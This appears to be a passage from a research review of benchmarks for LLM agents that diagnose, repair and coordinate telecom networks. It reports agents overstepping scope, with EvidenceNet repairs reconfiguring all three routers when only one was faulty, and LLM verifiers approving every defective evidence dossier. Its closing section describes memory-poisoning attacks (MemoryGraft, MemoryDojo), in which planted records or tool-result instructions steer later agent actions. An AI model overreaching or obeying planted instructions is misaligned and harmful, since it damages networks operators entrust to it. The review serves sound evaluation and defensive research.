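The effect of a longer tool list is also unclear, because Wang and colleagues varied the model and the size of the network but not the number of tools. There is reason to expect trouble, because a longer list lengthens every prompt. If each description takes 150 words, 30 tools add 4,500 words and 300 tools add 45,000. A longer list would probably also contain more tools with similar descriptions, such as three that read port counters on different makes of router. Researchers could test the effect by giving an agent the same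 incidents with 10, 30 and 300 tools.

As the average network grew from 11 nodes to 101, the agents detected faults about as often but were worse at locating and explaining them. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini processed almost twice as much text on the large networks but made slightly fewer tool calls.

### Naming a fault and showing the evidence

An agent can name the right fault without having checked for it. If a quarter of all faults are switched-off ports, an agent that always guesses "switched-off port" will be right a quarter of the time. An engineer should have evidence that the named fault is the cause before opening a firewall or restarting a router.

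*CTBench* (Yan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measures an agent's answer and its evidence separately. The 234 tasks come from real maintenance cases with confidential details removed. In 126, the agent diagnoses a fault by naming the device, the affected part and the cause. In the other 108, it reconstructs the path that traffic takes through the network. Fifteen engineers, averaging about 20 years of experience, wrote the tasks and listed the checks that would justify each answer.

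| Agent program and model | Diagnoses correct (%) | Listed checks made (%) | Paths correct (%) | Listed checks made (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 47.6 | 51.6 | 88.0 | 55.8 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 | 34.9 | 26.8 | 32.4 | 14.5 |
| Hermes Agent with Qwen3.7-Max | 25.4 | 35.0 | 40.7 | 20.3 |
| Hermes Agent with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.5 | 41.1 | 26.9 | 21.5 |

Five human experts each answered about 47 of the tasks, taking 40 to 60 minutes per task. They got 81.0% of the diagnoses and 96.3% of the paths right. The best agent came fairly close on paths but was far behind on diagnosis. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which did very well at configuration in NetConfArena, diagnosed fewer than one fault in five.

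GPT-5.5 got 60 diagnoses right but skipped at least one listed check in 47 of them. Sonnet 5.5 got 44 right and skipped at least one check in every one. The measure is strict, since an agent gets credit only for running the exact command on the exact device. The testers removed other commands that would reveal the same thing, so an agent that skipped a check lacked that piece of direct evidence, though it may have had enough without it. GPT-5.5 got 95 of the 108 paths right, and for those it made only 56% of the listed checks. Yan and colleagues report no evidence score for the human experts, who may take shortcuts too.

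In 19 diagnosis tasks, the command that would have shown the fault directly was unavailable, so the agent had to infer the fault from other signs. GPT-5.5 solved 7 of these tasks, and 14 when the researchers made the direct evidence available. Sonnet 5.5 solved 14 either way.

The most common error was reporting only one of several causes. In one case, a firewall blocked a user and a router's address list also omitted that user. GPT-5.5 reported only the firewall, and fixing that alone would have left the user offline. Of GPT-5.5's 66 wrong diagnoses, 28 missed a cause, 23 named the wrong kind of fault and 13 blamed the wrong device or part. Only one failed because the final answer was missing or unusable, compared with 12 of Qwen3.7-Max's 94 failures.

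No agent correctly diagnosed more than 11% of the tasks involving a switched-off port, though this fault seems easy to find. These 28 tasks contained 60 switched-off ports, and an answer counted as correct only if it was complete. GPT-5.5 usually recognised the type of fault but did not identify every switched-off port.

The program around the model also affects the result. Yan and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro in all three agent programs. It restored 29 paths in Codex and 29 in Hermes Agent, but it solved only 11 of the tasks in both. It attempted each task once in each program, so some of this difference may be due to chance. An operator who tests a model in one program and deploys it in another can't assume it will solve the same problems.

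An incorrect user complaint can also mislead an agent. *FaulT-Bench* (2026) contains 200 scenarios with user tickets, some of which name the wrong device, the wrong cause or a fault that doesn't exist. The three agents tested, including Claude Code, coped well when the ticket named the wrong device or cause. They did much worse when the reported fault didn't exist, and often blamed healthy devices. Requiring evidence of a fault would help here, since a working device shouldn't produce any.

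### From diagnosis to repair

CTBench and NIKA do not test whether an agent can fix the problems it finds. CTBench replays outputs that engineers recorded from real equipment, so an agent can ask to see a router's routes but cannot change the network. If it tries a command that nobody recorded, it gets a "permission denied" message. NIKA runs a live emulated network but scores only the diagnosis. Its developers plan to add checks of proposed repairs using Batfish.

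There is less evidence on repair. It includes NetArena's routing and Kubernetes tasks and NetAgentBench's two troubleshooting tasks. In *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks* (2026), agents working in several steps repaired configurations more successfully and more safely than models used without an agent. This suggests that the models in Cornetto could have done better with tools. According to the paper, however, an agent can't diagnose temporary faults or slow performance by analysing configurations offline. It would need live routing tables and packet records.

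Repair scores can't be estimated from diagnosis scores. An agent may diagnose a fault correctly and still fix it badly. It may also restore a connection without understanding why it failed, for instance by deleting a firewall rule that was there for good reason. A test that checks only whether computers can reach each other would count that deletion as a success.

### What emulation leaves out

Zhou and colleagues do not claim that an agent that succeeds in an emulator is ready for a working network. The most obvious difference is scale. Their routing network has at most 16 computers, and the large networks in NIKA average about a hundred nodes. Agents were already worse at locating faults in these larger networks, so their scores may not carry over to an operator with thousands of routers.

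NIKA also generates its traffic with load-testing programs and runs links at reduced speeds, so it can't reproduce faults that appear only at high speed or on specialised hardware. An agent's mistake in an emulator doesn't delay real calls, so it is hard to measure the harm an unsafe step would do. The emulator can return to its starting state afterwards, but a working network may not be able to.

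Each manufacturer's equipment has its own commands and quirks. NetArena's routing task uses ordinary Linux commands, and NetAgentBench uses one open-source routing program. NetConfArena runs manufacturers' own router software but does not cover networks that mix several makes. CTBench has recordings from several manufacturers, and its results suggest that variety makes diagnosis harder. GPT-5.5 diagnosed 66.7% of faults correctly when the solution involved one manufacturer and one type of device, and 39.1% when it involved more. However, the two groups contained different tasks, so the second may have been harder for other reasons.

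These tests also normally leave out configuration changes made by other people and programs once the fault is in place. Twabi and colleagues prove that, in their model, the same commands applied to the same starting state always produce the same score. This isn't guaranteed in the production networks where companies use agents to diagnose faults, because an engineer or an energy-saving program may change something between two of the agent's steps.

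Such changes would also make safety harder to measure. If the laboratory loses its connection just after the agent acts, the formula counts the step as unsafe, even if somebody else unplugged a cable. Testers could study this in an emulator by running a script that makes legitimate changes while the agent works, then running the same script without the agent for comparison.

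## Tests of coordination across domains

Repair agents in emulated networks can often reach every device, but an operator has good reason not to give one agent that much authority over a working network. An agent that can write to only 300 of 3,000 routers can directly misconfigure at most a tenth of them. Errors may still spread beyond those routers, because a router can pass a bad route to its neighbours, but they can start in fewer places. Different teams or companies may also run different domains and refuse to share control.

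Dividing authority among agents makes it harder to know whether a job is finished. Suppose three agents prepare the hospital's video link. The radio agent marks video packets as class 4, the core agent passes them on unchanged, and the transport agent gives priority to class 5. All three controllers accept the changes and each agent completes its own task, but the video gets no priority. Finding the fault requires comparing a radio setting with a transport setting, and none of the agents can see both.

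### Conflicts between control applications

Open RAN networks had a version of this problem before anyone used language models to control them. The faster controller runs applications called xApps, which may come from different vendors and change radio settings without information about each other's planned changes. These changes can conflict, much like those of the energy and capacity controllers in Belter and Głąbowski's carrier example.

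Suppose two xApps control a cell with two carriers, each 35% busy. One xApp saves energy and the other reduces delay. The energy xApp switches off a carrier whenever the load is below 40%, which leaves the other carrier 70% busy. The delay xApp adds a carrier whenever the load passes 60%, so it switches the first one back on. The load on each carrier returns to 35% and the cycle repeats, although each xApp's rule is sensible on its own.

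Engineers distinguish three types of conflict. *Towards xApp Conflict Evaluation with Explainable Machine Learning and Causal Inference* (2025) defines them with a graph whose arrows run from xApps to the parameters they control, and from parameters to the performance measures they affect.

| Conflict | Pattern in the graph | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Two xApps control the same parameter | The energy xApp lowers a cell's transmit power and the latency xApp raises it |
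| Indirect | They control different parameters that affect the same measure | One lowers transmit power, the other changes when phones switch cells, and both changes affect delay |
| Implicit | They pursue different measures, but one xApp's parameter has a hidden effect on the other's measure | Saving energy in one cell causes dropped calls in the next |

A controller can detect a direct conflict by comparing requests, but to detect an indirect one it needs a catalogue of which parameters affect which measures. The system in *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (2026) has such a catalogue and labels a conflict implicit when it observes an effect missing from the catalogue, by which time the effect has already reached the network. *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026) describes one such case, in which energy saving and load balancing together leave phones with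 weak signals and more failed moves between cells.

The simplest remedy, described in *Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN* (2025), is for the controller to give one xApp priority and reject conflicting requests from the others. This would stop the carrier from switching on and off, but the energy xApp might never save any energy in that cell. Some other methods restore the old settings after performance falls, so customers may notice the problem before the controller fixes it.

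Recent tests have concentrated on direct conflicts. The triage study simulates an energy-saving xApp and a coverage xApp that both set transmit power, and *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) deals with a very similar pair. Direct conflicts are a reasonable place to start, but success on them is little evidence of how well a system handles conflicts that a controller can't find by comparing requests. Those conflicts are also hard to test, because running several xApps together may not produce any.

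Li and colleagues measured what can go wrong when software checks related decisions one at a time. Each test case had several stages, and each stage used up part of a quota. A conventional program that checked each stage separately got all 120 cases right when the stages had separate quotas, but only 60 when they shared one. A program that checked the stages together got all 120 right both times. The size of the drop depends on how the researchers chose the cases, but it occurred without a language model.

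### EvidenceNet's rule for finishing a job

*Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (Zhang, Huang and Qiu, 2026) describes EvidenceNet, a system that decides when several agents have finished a shared task. The decision matters because an operator may act on it by starting a service, moving traffic or removing a backup path. The agents plan changes, propose commands and suggest repairs, but they can't declare their own success. Ordinary software between each agent and the routers rejects any command outside the agent's scope and any change disguised as a query.

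For each task, a completion contract lists the observations that would show the intended result. Its smallest item, an observation atom, specifies which router to query, the exact command, how to read the output, what counts as success and how recent the output must be. Checking that two routers recognise each other as neighbours takes two atoms, one for each direction. A contract for the video link could require observations of the packet class on the radio side and the priority class on the transport side, and require that the two match.

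Fixed software called the evidence broker turns each answer into a record of who asked, which router answered, the command, the full output and the time. The record also includes a hash, a short fingerprint of the output that can be used to check whether it was later changed. An agent can't create or edit a record by writing text.

The broker also keeps a count called the network epoch, which goes up by one after every successful configuration command sent through the system. Suppose the broker records the radio marking at epoch 12, and an agent then edits a transport router. The edit raises the epoch to 13, so the broker treats the radio record as stale and has to collect it again, even if the edit could not have affected the radio side.

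The records for a task form a dossier *D*. EvidenceNet accepts the task as complete only if *A* is true in

*A*(*D*) = *C* ∧ *X* ∧ *V* ∧ (*B* ∧ *F* ∧ *Q* ∧ *S* for every atom),

where ∧ means "and".

| Term | Condition | Judged by |
|---|---|---|
| *C* | Every atom has a usable record and exactly one ruling from the verifier | Fixed software |
| *X* | Records that should agree with each other do | Fixed software |
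| *B* | The record has the right source, command and request, and its hash matches | Fixed software |
| *F* | The record is from the current epoch | Fixed software |
| *Q* | The output meets the atom's success condition | Fixed software |
| *S* | The verifier finds that the record supports the atom | Language model |
| *V* | The verifier recommends accepting the task | Language model |

The verifier can block a task but can't overrule a failed check. If the rule rejects a task, Zhang and colleagues let the agents attempt only one repair, to prevent a series of harmful changes. The broker then collects all the evidence again.

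### Testing the evidence

The prototype ran six routing tasks on small emulated networks. Each authority scope was a single router with its own agent, and the agents normally used GPT-5.4 mini. A separate program, hidden from the agents, evaluated the network's final state.

Zhang and colleagues first recorded the commands from 45 agent runs, 15 on each of three tasks, and replayed them on fresh copies of the networks. The network met every requirement in 32 of the 45 replays. A comparison method that used only the commands and the routers' immediate replies accepted none of the replays. EvidenceNet, which queried the routers after the changes, accepted all 32 successful replays and no others.

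The comparison shows that an accepted command is poor evidence of a network-wide result. It is weaker evidence of how EvidenceNet would compare with other sensible methods, because the losing method had no observations from after the change. The sample of 13 failures is also small. If the failures were independent, a system that wrongly accepted 20% of failures would still have about a 5% chance of rejecting all 13.

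In the next test, the researchers tampered with the evidence. They replayed one successful run from each task three times under each of several conditions. In nine dossiers a record came from the wrong router, in nine another record had replaced the right one, and in nine the evidence predated a fault that the researchers had since introduced. A method that read only the content of the records accepted all 27 dossiers, while EvidenceNet's fixed checks rejected them all. Adding the verifier changed none of these decisions.

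In 18 of the 27 cases, the network was working. Rejecting those dossiers was still right, because the evidence did not establish that it worked, but such caution would cause delays for an operator. In the nine stale cases, the network was broken, and accepting the old evidence could have sent customers' traffic onto a faulty path.

### Verifiers that accepted every defect

Zhang and colleagues then tested the verifier on its own. They took six sound dossiers and made four altered copies of each, with one visible defect per copy:

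- an outdated snapshot;
- output from a command that the contract did not list;
- an observation that a later one contradicted;
- a monitoring summary presented as a router's raw output.

The fixed checks had no rules for these defects, so only the verifier could catch them. One verifier used GPT-5.4 mini and the other GPT-5.3 Codex Spark. Each read every dossier three times and never changed its decision. Both accepted all 24 altered dossiers, so neither repeating the check nor requiring the two verifiers to agree would have caught the defects.

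A small rule-based checker rejected all 24 altered dossiers and accepted the six sound ones. Its author knew which four defects to look for, so the test does not show how the checker would handle a new one. The result does suggest that engineers should write a rule for a known defect rather than rely on a model to detect it. Zhang and colleagues accept that they found no benefit from the verifier. They propose testing it on unfamiliar evidence that no obvious rule could check, which would be a fairer test of what a language model could add.

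Models can also be too cautious about conflicting evidence. Li and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on deciding where to run software. It handled all 120 cases correctly when two data sources currently disagreed, but only about 2 of 120 when the disagreement had already been resolved. A conventional program got every case right in both conditions. A verifier that behaved like the model would avoid accepting contradictory records but might block a job long after an engineer had resolved the contradiction.

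### Repairs that reached too far

In the repair test, the researchers introduced three faults, each on one router: a wrong number for a neighbouring network, a route filter attached in the wrong place and a wrong network type. They tested each fault three times with repair disabled and three times with one repair attempt allowed. All nine runs without repair failed, and all nine with repair succeeded.

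Every repair sent configuration commands to all three routers, although only one was known to need fixing. Some of the commands may have repeated existing settings, but this still weakens the main argument for dividing authority. Each agent stayed within its own scope, but the repair coordinator involved all of them, so together they could change the whole network. Limiting the number of attempts does not limit how much a repair can change. Zhang and colleagues suggest authorising a specific list of routers and operations before the repair begins, but they have not tested this.

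The epoch rule may also force frequent restarts on a busy network. Suppose other changes arrive at random, once a minute on average, and collecting a dossier takes two minutes. The chance of finishing before another change makes the evidence stale is *e*⁻² ≈ 0.14, so the system would have to start again about six times out of seven. A finer rule could discard only the records that a change might affect, but it would need a reliable account of how changes spread, including indirect effects on routes. A controller needs the same information to detect indirect conflicts between xApps.

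EvidenceNet also queries routers one after another, so it never captures the state of the whole network at a single moment. It doesn't detect changes that bypass its own interfaces, and it relies on routers to report their state accurately. If a contract omits a requirement, a job that doesn't meet it will still pass. The prototype covers six tasks, with one routing program and one router per scope, which is enough to show that the mechanism works but not how often it would fail in a domain with hundreds of devices and several teams making changes.

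### Roles and messages

Another way to coordinate domains is to give each agent a role and have one direct the others, as in Jiang and colleagues' three-agent design. *An Agentic Framework for Intent Co-Creation in 6G NaaS* (2026) adds more negotiation before any change is made. A co-creation agent divides a request into questions for domain-expert agents, which check feasibility and return settings. After confirmation, ordinary controllers carry out the plan, so the models never operate the equipment. As with Bimo and colleagues' contract, a bad plan would still be carried out as written.

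The orchestrator in *From Reactive to Agentic Resilience* (2026) turns one instruction into different directives for different radio sites. If an operator wants to save money across the network but also expects a crowd to leave a stadium, the orchestrator can apply the saving everywhere and hold extra capacity only at the cells near the stadium. A directive can include a minimum capacity and the time of an expected surge. The orchestrator stays idle until an operator issues an instruction, so it adds no delay to routine control. The lower levels apply its directives without further review, so an error in the time of the surge could reach every affected site.

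Role-based systems may not need the largest models. *Performance Comparison of IBN orchestration using LLM and SLMs* (2026) reports that small models in a hierarchy of agents were as accurate as large ones and finished about 20% faster. This is useful for an operator that wants to run a model in each domain. However, the result covers only that study's orchestration tasks, and Soliman and colleagues' small model hallucinated regularly in a different design.

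The agents need a common message format. The Model Context Protocol connects an agent to tools, while the Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A, connects agents to each other. *A Tutorial on Cognitive Biases in Agentic AI-Driven 6G Autonomous Networks* (Chergui, Rezazadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes messages with fields for the sender's intent, proposal and reason. A message might be a proposal, a counter-proposal, a request for an explanation, a rejection or a commitment. The agents also need shared definitions of terms such as "delay". A message committing to a change doesn't prove that the change was made, so someone still has to query the router afterwards.

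### Anchoring on a first offer

Agents may need to bargain over a scarce resource, such as radio bandwidth shared by two network slices. One agent proposes a division, the other accepts it or makes a counter-offer, and they continue until they agree or run out of rounds.

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to an initial number even when it is a poor guide. Suppose a slice needs 30 MHz tonight, but its agent opens negotiations with last week's figure of 50 MHz. The agents might settle at 45 MHz and leave 15 MHz powered unnecessarily. The agreement would meet every delay limit, so an operator who looked only at the service customers received would not notice the waste.

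In their tutorial, Chergui and colleagues replaced fixed opening offers with random ones drawn from a truncated Weibull distribution, a flexible probability curve cut off outside the permitted range. With varied starting points, the agents found agreements that doubled energy savings, reaching a peak of 25%, while the slices stayed within their delay limits. The agents ran on a model with 1 billion parameters that answered in less than a second. Lower delay and energy use were also reported in a companion experiment on bias from shared memory.

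The result is good evidence that a fixed opening offer can waste energy in this simulation, but weaker evidence that language models have a general anchoring bias, because the experiment changed starting points that the researchers supplied. The agents also saved energy by letting delay run closer to its limit. Whether that is wise depends on how often delay rises unexpectedly.

### Neglect of rare long delays

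Mostly the same team studied that problem in *LLM-Based Agentic Negotiation for 6G* (Chergui, Rezazadeh and colleagues, 2025). An average can hide rare but serious delays. If 95 of 100 packets take 5 ms and the other five take 40 ms, the average is 6.75 ms. An agent that looks only at the average would conclude that the slice meets a 10 ms limit, although one packet in 20 takes four times the limit.

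The researchers used conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance that averages the worst outcomes. For a delay *L* and a confidence level α,

CVaR_α(*L*) = E[*L* | *L* > VaR_α(*L*)],

where VaR_α(*L*) is the delay that marks the start of the worst 1 − α of cases. In the example, the average of the worst 5% is 40 ms, so the slice clearly fails. Chergui and colleagues set α at 0.99999 in their definition, which looks at the worst one case in 100,000, although they give 0.999999 elsewhere.

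Each agent used a digital twin to simulate many possible delays for a proposed division. It then adjusted the risk for its confidence in the forecast. With μ as the mean of the simulated delays and σ as their standard deviation,

confidence = max(0, 1 − σ/μ)

adjusted risk = CVaR / max(0.1, confidence).

The adjustment applies when confidence is below 0.9. If the mean is 4 ms, the standard deviation 1 ms and the CVaR 6 ms, confidence is 0.75 and the adjusted risk is 8 ms. The agent also kept a 20% safety margin, so this proposal would just pass a 10 ms limit.

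This measure of confidence falls when the simulated delays vary widely. But a twin can produce consistent forecasts from wrong data, and the agent would then have high confidence in a bad forecast.

The simulation had one slice for ordinary mobile data, with a limit of 50 ms, and one for urgent traffic, with a limit of 10 ms. The two slices shared 100 MHz of bandwidth and a fixed amount of computing power. In each of 200 negotiations, the agents had up to five rounds to agree. The language model made one proposal per turn, and a conventional search algorithm then adjusted the amounts.

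| Result | Agents using the average | Agents using tail risk |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches of the urgent slice's 10 ms limit | 11 | 0 |
| Typical energy saving | 26–30% | 2–15% |
| Average time for the model to respond | 1.44 s | 1.29 s |

The tail-risk agents gained reliability by keeping more bandwidth and computing power in reserve. An operator could reasonably prefer this trade-off for remote surgery but not for film downloads. The response times suit the slower Open RAN controller but not the faster one.

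The size of the improvement is less certain. The "biased" agent was a rule that considered only the average, not a language model observed to neglect risk. With the paper's settings, the rule accepted only an average delay for urgent traffic between 9.5 and 10 ms and treated anything lower as wasteful. An agent that aims for an average just below the limit can be expected to exceed it often. The tail-risk agent differed in both its measure and its target, which was an adjusted risk between 5.6 and 8 ms. A fairer comparison would give the average-based rule the same 20% margin and count how many of the 11 breaches remained.

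One of the reported delay figures is also hard to reconcile with the breaches. Chergui and colleagues put the urgent slice's 99.999th percentile delay at 7.4 ms under the average-based rule, which means that only one delay in 100,000 should exceed 7.4 ms. Yet they report 11 breaches of 10 ms in 200 negotiations. They attribute the breaches to a "remaining 5% tail", so the figure may really be a 95th percentile. Zero breaches in 200 trials also does not establish a breach rate as low as one in 100,000. If the trials were independent, a true rate of up to 1.5% would be consistent with that result.

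In the two negotiation studies, random opening offers save energy by using slack, whereas the tail-risk rule preserves slack and so saves less energy. Researchers could combine the two methods, using random offers to explore possible agreements and the tail-risk rule to reject dangerous ones. They would also need to run the conventional search without the language model, because neither study's comparison shows how much the model contributes.

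### Domains with different owners

A simulated negotiation can reveal a flaw in a bargaining rule. If agents breach a delay limit even with accurate data and simple traffic, there is little reason to trust their rule in a working network. Simulation can also measure how much is lost by being cautious, as with the energy savings above. These results are most relevant when one operator owns both slices and can choose how both agents behave.

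Different owners may have reasons to mislead each other. If two companies share 100 MHz and each needs 50, each may ask for 70 because it expects the other to exaggerate. In the tail-risk study, neither agent had a reason to lie about its needs or break an agreement after making it. Each had a private digital twin, but the researchers designed both agents, and the two followed the same strategy in each comparison and started from a shared memory.

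*Inter-Agent Conflict and Resolution* (2026), an Internet-Draft that surveys proposed ways to deal with competing interests, includes coordination through prices. If each extra megahertz costs money, asking for 70 when 50 is enough becomes expensive. But prices can favour the richest customer over the most urgent one, so an operator would probably still reserve capacity for emergency services.

EvidenceNet's assumptions are also harder to defend across companies. In a trusted system, its broker can prove which router an observation came from, but not that the observation is accurate. A supplier that must pay a penalty for slow service has a motive to report fast service. The customer would also want measurements from its own equipment, and the two companies would have to agree in advance on what to do when the measurements differ.

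In *Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III*, the mobile operators' alliance NGMN considers early forms of coordination between domains feasible today. That is plausible for cooperative domains with narrow tasks. *Agentic AI for Intent Management and Control in Autonomous Communication Networks* (2026) lets one domain's agent delegate an intent to another domain, but leaves implementing and testing cross-domain optimisation to future work. A useful next experiment would give two organisations separate agents, private data and conflicting goals, and reward one of them for overstating its needs. It could measure how often the agents reach an agreement and how often the network then meets its terms.

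## Tests of long-lived memory

An agent's persistent memory saves work while the network stays the same. If the network has changed, the agent may repeat a decision that is no longer right. Tests that start with an empty memory can't reveal this problem, so researchers have begun to test agents whose memory already contains records.

Only one of the studies below models a network. The others used general agents doing office, software or household tasks. They are useful evidence about memory software and how language models treat stored notes, but the rates would probably differ for a network operator's tasks and records.

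### How a correct record becomes wrong

A network agent may store several kinds of information, and each can go out of date in its own way.

| Kind of record | Example | What could make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Topology fact | The northern path has 40 Gbps of spare capacity | Engineers replace equipment |
| Past incident | A worn optical module corrupted packets on this link | The same symptom has a new cause |
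| Procedure | Restart the service when its health check fails | The record omits a condition |
| Negotiated agreement | Two slices split 100 MHz equally | One slice gains customers |
| Operator preference | Leave the hospital's link alone during the day | The hospital changes its hours |

At the end of a task, the program around the model writes a record, which may be a full log or a short summary. To save space, it may merge similar records or condense several into a general rule. For a new task, it retrieves only the few best matches, based on shared words, similar meaning or links between records. If new information contradicts a record, the program may overwrite the text or mark the old version as invalid. It may also delete records, often the oldest, to make room.

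Suppose a link between two towns starts losing packets in the evenings, when its traffic peaks at 18 Gbps. The agent fixes the problem by moving the traffic to a northern path.

| Month | Stage | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| March | Writing | The program records the losses, the higher routing metric that moved the traffic, the northern path's 40 Gbps of spare capacity and the good result |
| April | Condensing | A model shortens the record to "Evening losses on this link: raise its metric" |
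| June | Revision | Engineers move the northern path to equipment that carries only 10 Gbps, but no software connects this change to the record |
| September | Retrieval | The losses return, the record matches, and the agent raises the metric again |

The northern path now receives 18 Gbps and can carry only 10 Gbps, so it drops at least 44% of the traffic. The record still describes March accurately, but the condition that made the fix work stopped holding in April. An agent that still had that condition in memory could have checked the path's capacity with one query. Deleting every record after three months would have prevented the mistake, but it would also have removed many records that were still correct.

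### Collective memory in a simulated 6G network

Chergui, Rezazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Unbiased Collective Memory for Efficient LLM-Based Agentic 6G Cross-Domain Management*, studied a memory shared by two agents that serve one network slice. The radio agent wants to save energy by using less bandwidth. The edge agent wants to reduce delay by running processors faster. The delay target allows at most 10% of packets to take longer than 10 ms. Packets pass through both domains, so the agents can meet this target with less bandwidth and faster processors, or with more bandwidth and slower processors.

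Each record contains the conditions at the time, the bandwidth and processor speed the agents chose, and the result. The software retrieves five records for each decision. Chergui and colleagues locate bias in this retrieval step, because even a balanced store can give an agent a lopsided sample. Let *q*(*m*) be the probability of retrieving record *m*, and *p*(*m*) the probability that a representative sample would include it. Their Retrieval Bias Index is

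*B* = Σ *q*(*m*) ln(*q*(*m*)/*p*(*m*)),

summed over all records. It is zero when the two distributions match. Suppose a representative sample would be half successes and half failures, but the agent retrieves nine successes for every failure. That imbalance alone gives 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37. Failures are worth retrieving because they show how little bandwidth is too little.

The index also has components for a memory's bias towards recent records (temporal bias), successes (confirmation bias) and a few familiar situations (availability bias).

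Because the network is a mathematical model, the researchers could calculate good settings in advance. The lowest bandwidth that meets the delay target is 13.4 MHz, with processors running at a combined 36.2 GHz. They also calculated a fair bargain between the agents, which maximises

(1 − *b*/40) × (1 − Ψ/0.1),

where *b* is the bandwidth in MHz, 40 is the maximum, and Ψ is an upper bound on the probability that a packet takes longer than 10 ms. The fair bargain is 17.6 MHz and 45 GHz, the processors' maximum.

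To correct the bias towards successes, the software adds a bonus δ to the retrieval score of every failure. This should change the ratio of successes to failures from *r* to *r*e^(−δ). In a test on a fixed store, *r* was 9.91, so a bonus of ln 9.91 ≈ 2.29 should have produced an even mix. The formula was accurate to within about 6% for bonuses up to 1. At a bonus of 3, the measured ratio was 1.60 instead of the predicted 0.49, because the software had run out of failures to retrieve, so an even mix was impossible in this test. Chergui and colleagues' design reserves space for failures when it deletes records, because retrieval can't compensate for deleted evidence.

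The design also checks records before storing them and rejects any whose stated result differs from the measured one. It gives a digital twin's forecast less weight than a measurement. It also links each failed setting to the one that later worked, so an agent can find the repair along with the fault.

The researchers compared this memory with several others. Distance in the table is from the fair bargain.

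| Memory | Average bandwidth above the minimum (MHz) | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected memory | 1.58 | 4.66 |
| Linked notes (A-MEM) | 1.58 | 4.82 |
| Most recent records | 2.22 | 4.89 |
| Similar records, without the correction | 2.05 | 5.13 |
| Recent, important and relevant records | 2.97 | 6.18 |
| Lessons from past failures (Reflexion) | 7.33 | 6.22 |
| No memory | 9.39 | 7.00 |

Agents without memory used 22.8 MHz of bandwidth on average, and those with the corrected memory used 15.0 MHz. Energy use is proportional to bandwidth in this model, so the corrected memory cut radio energy by about a third.

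The correction itself made much less difference. The memory of recent records had a bias of 9.62, almost all of it temporal, compared with 0.76 for the corrected memory. Yet the distance fell only from 4.89 to 4.66, and the corrected memory's distance varied by about 0.20 between repeated runs. A-MEM came second on distance despite having the second-highest bias. Chergui and colleagues write that the two rankings agree closely, but these results suggest that they are rather loosely related. The distance also combines megahertz of bandwidth with gigahertz of processor speed, so its size depends partly on the choice of units.

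For delay, the study offers a bound instead of a measured improvement. Compared with a representative memory and a perfect digital twin, the probability of exceeding 10 ms rises by at most

√(*B*/2) + √(*E*/2),

where *E* measures the twin's error. Even with a perfect twin, a bias of 0.76 gives a bound of 0.62, so breaches could be up to 62 percentage points more common. For the memory of recent records the bound is above 1, which says nothing about a probability. Chergui and colleagues concede that the bound is too loose to serve as a guarantee when bias is high.

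They also replaced the language model with a fixed decision rule to isolate the effect of memory. This is a sensible way to compare retrieval methods, but it does not show what a model would do with the same records.

### True records and bad rules

Experiments on general agents provide some evidence on that question. *MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 1,016 cases, each with a sound version of a memory and a corrupted one. In one case, a new software release fails its health check. The sound rule is to restart the service if the release is running only on a canary, an isolated trial installation with no live customers, and otherwise to return to the previous release. The corrupted rule is to restart the service whenever the check fails, so an agent that follows it could restart a faulty release that customers are using.

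The testers removed the condition from this rule themselves, so the case shows the effect of an over-general rule but not how often agents write one. In other cases, the agent built the rule from records the testers supplied. The table gives the lowest and highest rates among the six models on multiple-choice questions. A question counted only if the model answered it correctly both without memory and with the sound memory.

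| What the testers changed | Model switched to the wrong action (%) |
|---|---|
| The stored rule itself | 20–91 |
| Some true records, which they replaced with invented ones | 19–79 |
| The mix of situations that the true records covered | 47–71 |
| Which true records the memory kept | 52–84 |
| The order in which the agent processed the same true records | 37–95 |

The last three rows are especially relevant to network management because they involve no false records. A memory that keeps only the latest repairs, or updates its rule after each one, might produce similar errors by accident. But the testers chose these records and their order to mislead the models. When they shuffled the records at random, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the right action 77.5% of the time, compared with 42.1% in the misleading order. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 83.5% and 62.4%. Half of the records in these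 cases supported the wrong action, so the models might do better still with a typical store.

An over-general rule can also pass ordinary tests. After learning from a misleading mix of situations, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right 99.4% of the time in situations where the rule was valid and 26.7% of the time in others. An operator who tested the restart rule only on canaries would find nothing wrong with it.

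In the cases where the testers had chosen which records to keep, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's share of right actions rose from 28.8% to 96.2% when it could learn from every record instead. Building the rule from all the records at once, rather than revising it after each one, nearly eliminated the effect of the records' order. Pan and colleagues tested this only on short histories, and it could require much more computation for an agent with thousands of past incidents.

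### Planted records and memory repair

An attacker can also put bad records into memory through a document that the agent reads. Unlike hostile text that acts within one session, a stored instruction may affect an unrelated task weeks later.

In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) tested how false accounts of past successes affect what an agent retrieves from memory. They had an agent build a memory with 100 sound records and 10 that recommended unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping validation, as proven methods. They then gave it 12 ordinary requests. The unsafe records made up 9% of the memory but 48% of the records retrieved (23 of 48). A mostly sound memory can therefore still supply a lot of bad advice. However, the test was small, and they wrote the unsafe records to resemble common requests. They used one agent program with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and measured retrieval rather than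 harmful actions.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) also measured actions. The researchers planted one instruction in the result of a tool call and followed its effect through later tasks with five memory systems. When the later tasks were of the same kind, agents using GPT-5.6 Luna carried out a basic instruction in 8–21% of them. After the researchers refined the instruction for each memory system, the range was 9–46%.

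In mixed runs of up to 60 sessions, the effect declined with four of the five memory systems. With the fifth, Letta, which keeps some core information available in every session, it stayed at about 15% of tasks. When the memory already contained about 50 harmless conversations, the rate was between 0% and 5%, because the planted record had to compete with them. Even so, 45% of these runs with the worst-affected system included at least one harmful action, so a low rate per task can still add up to a serious problem for an agent that works every day.

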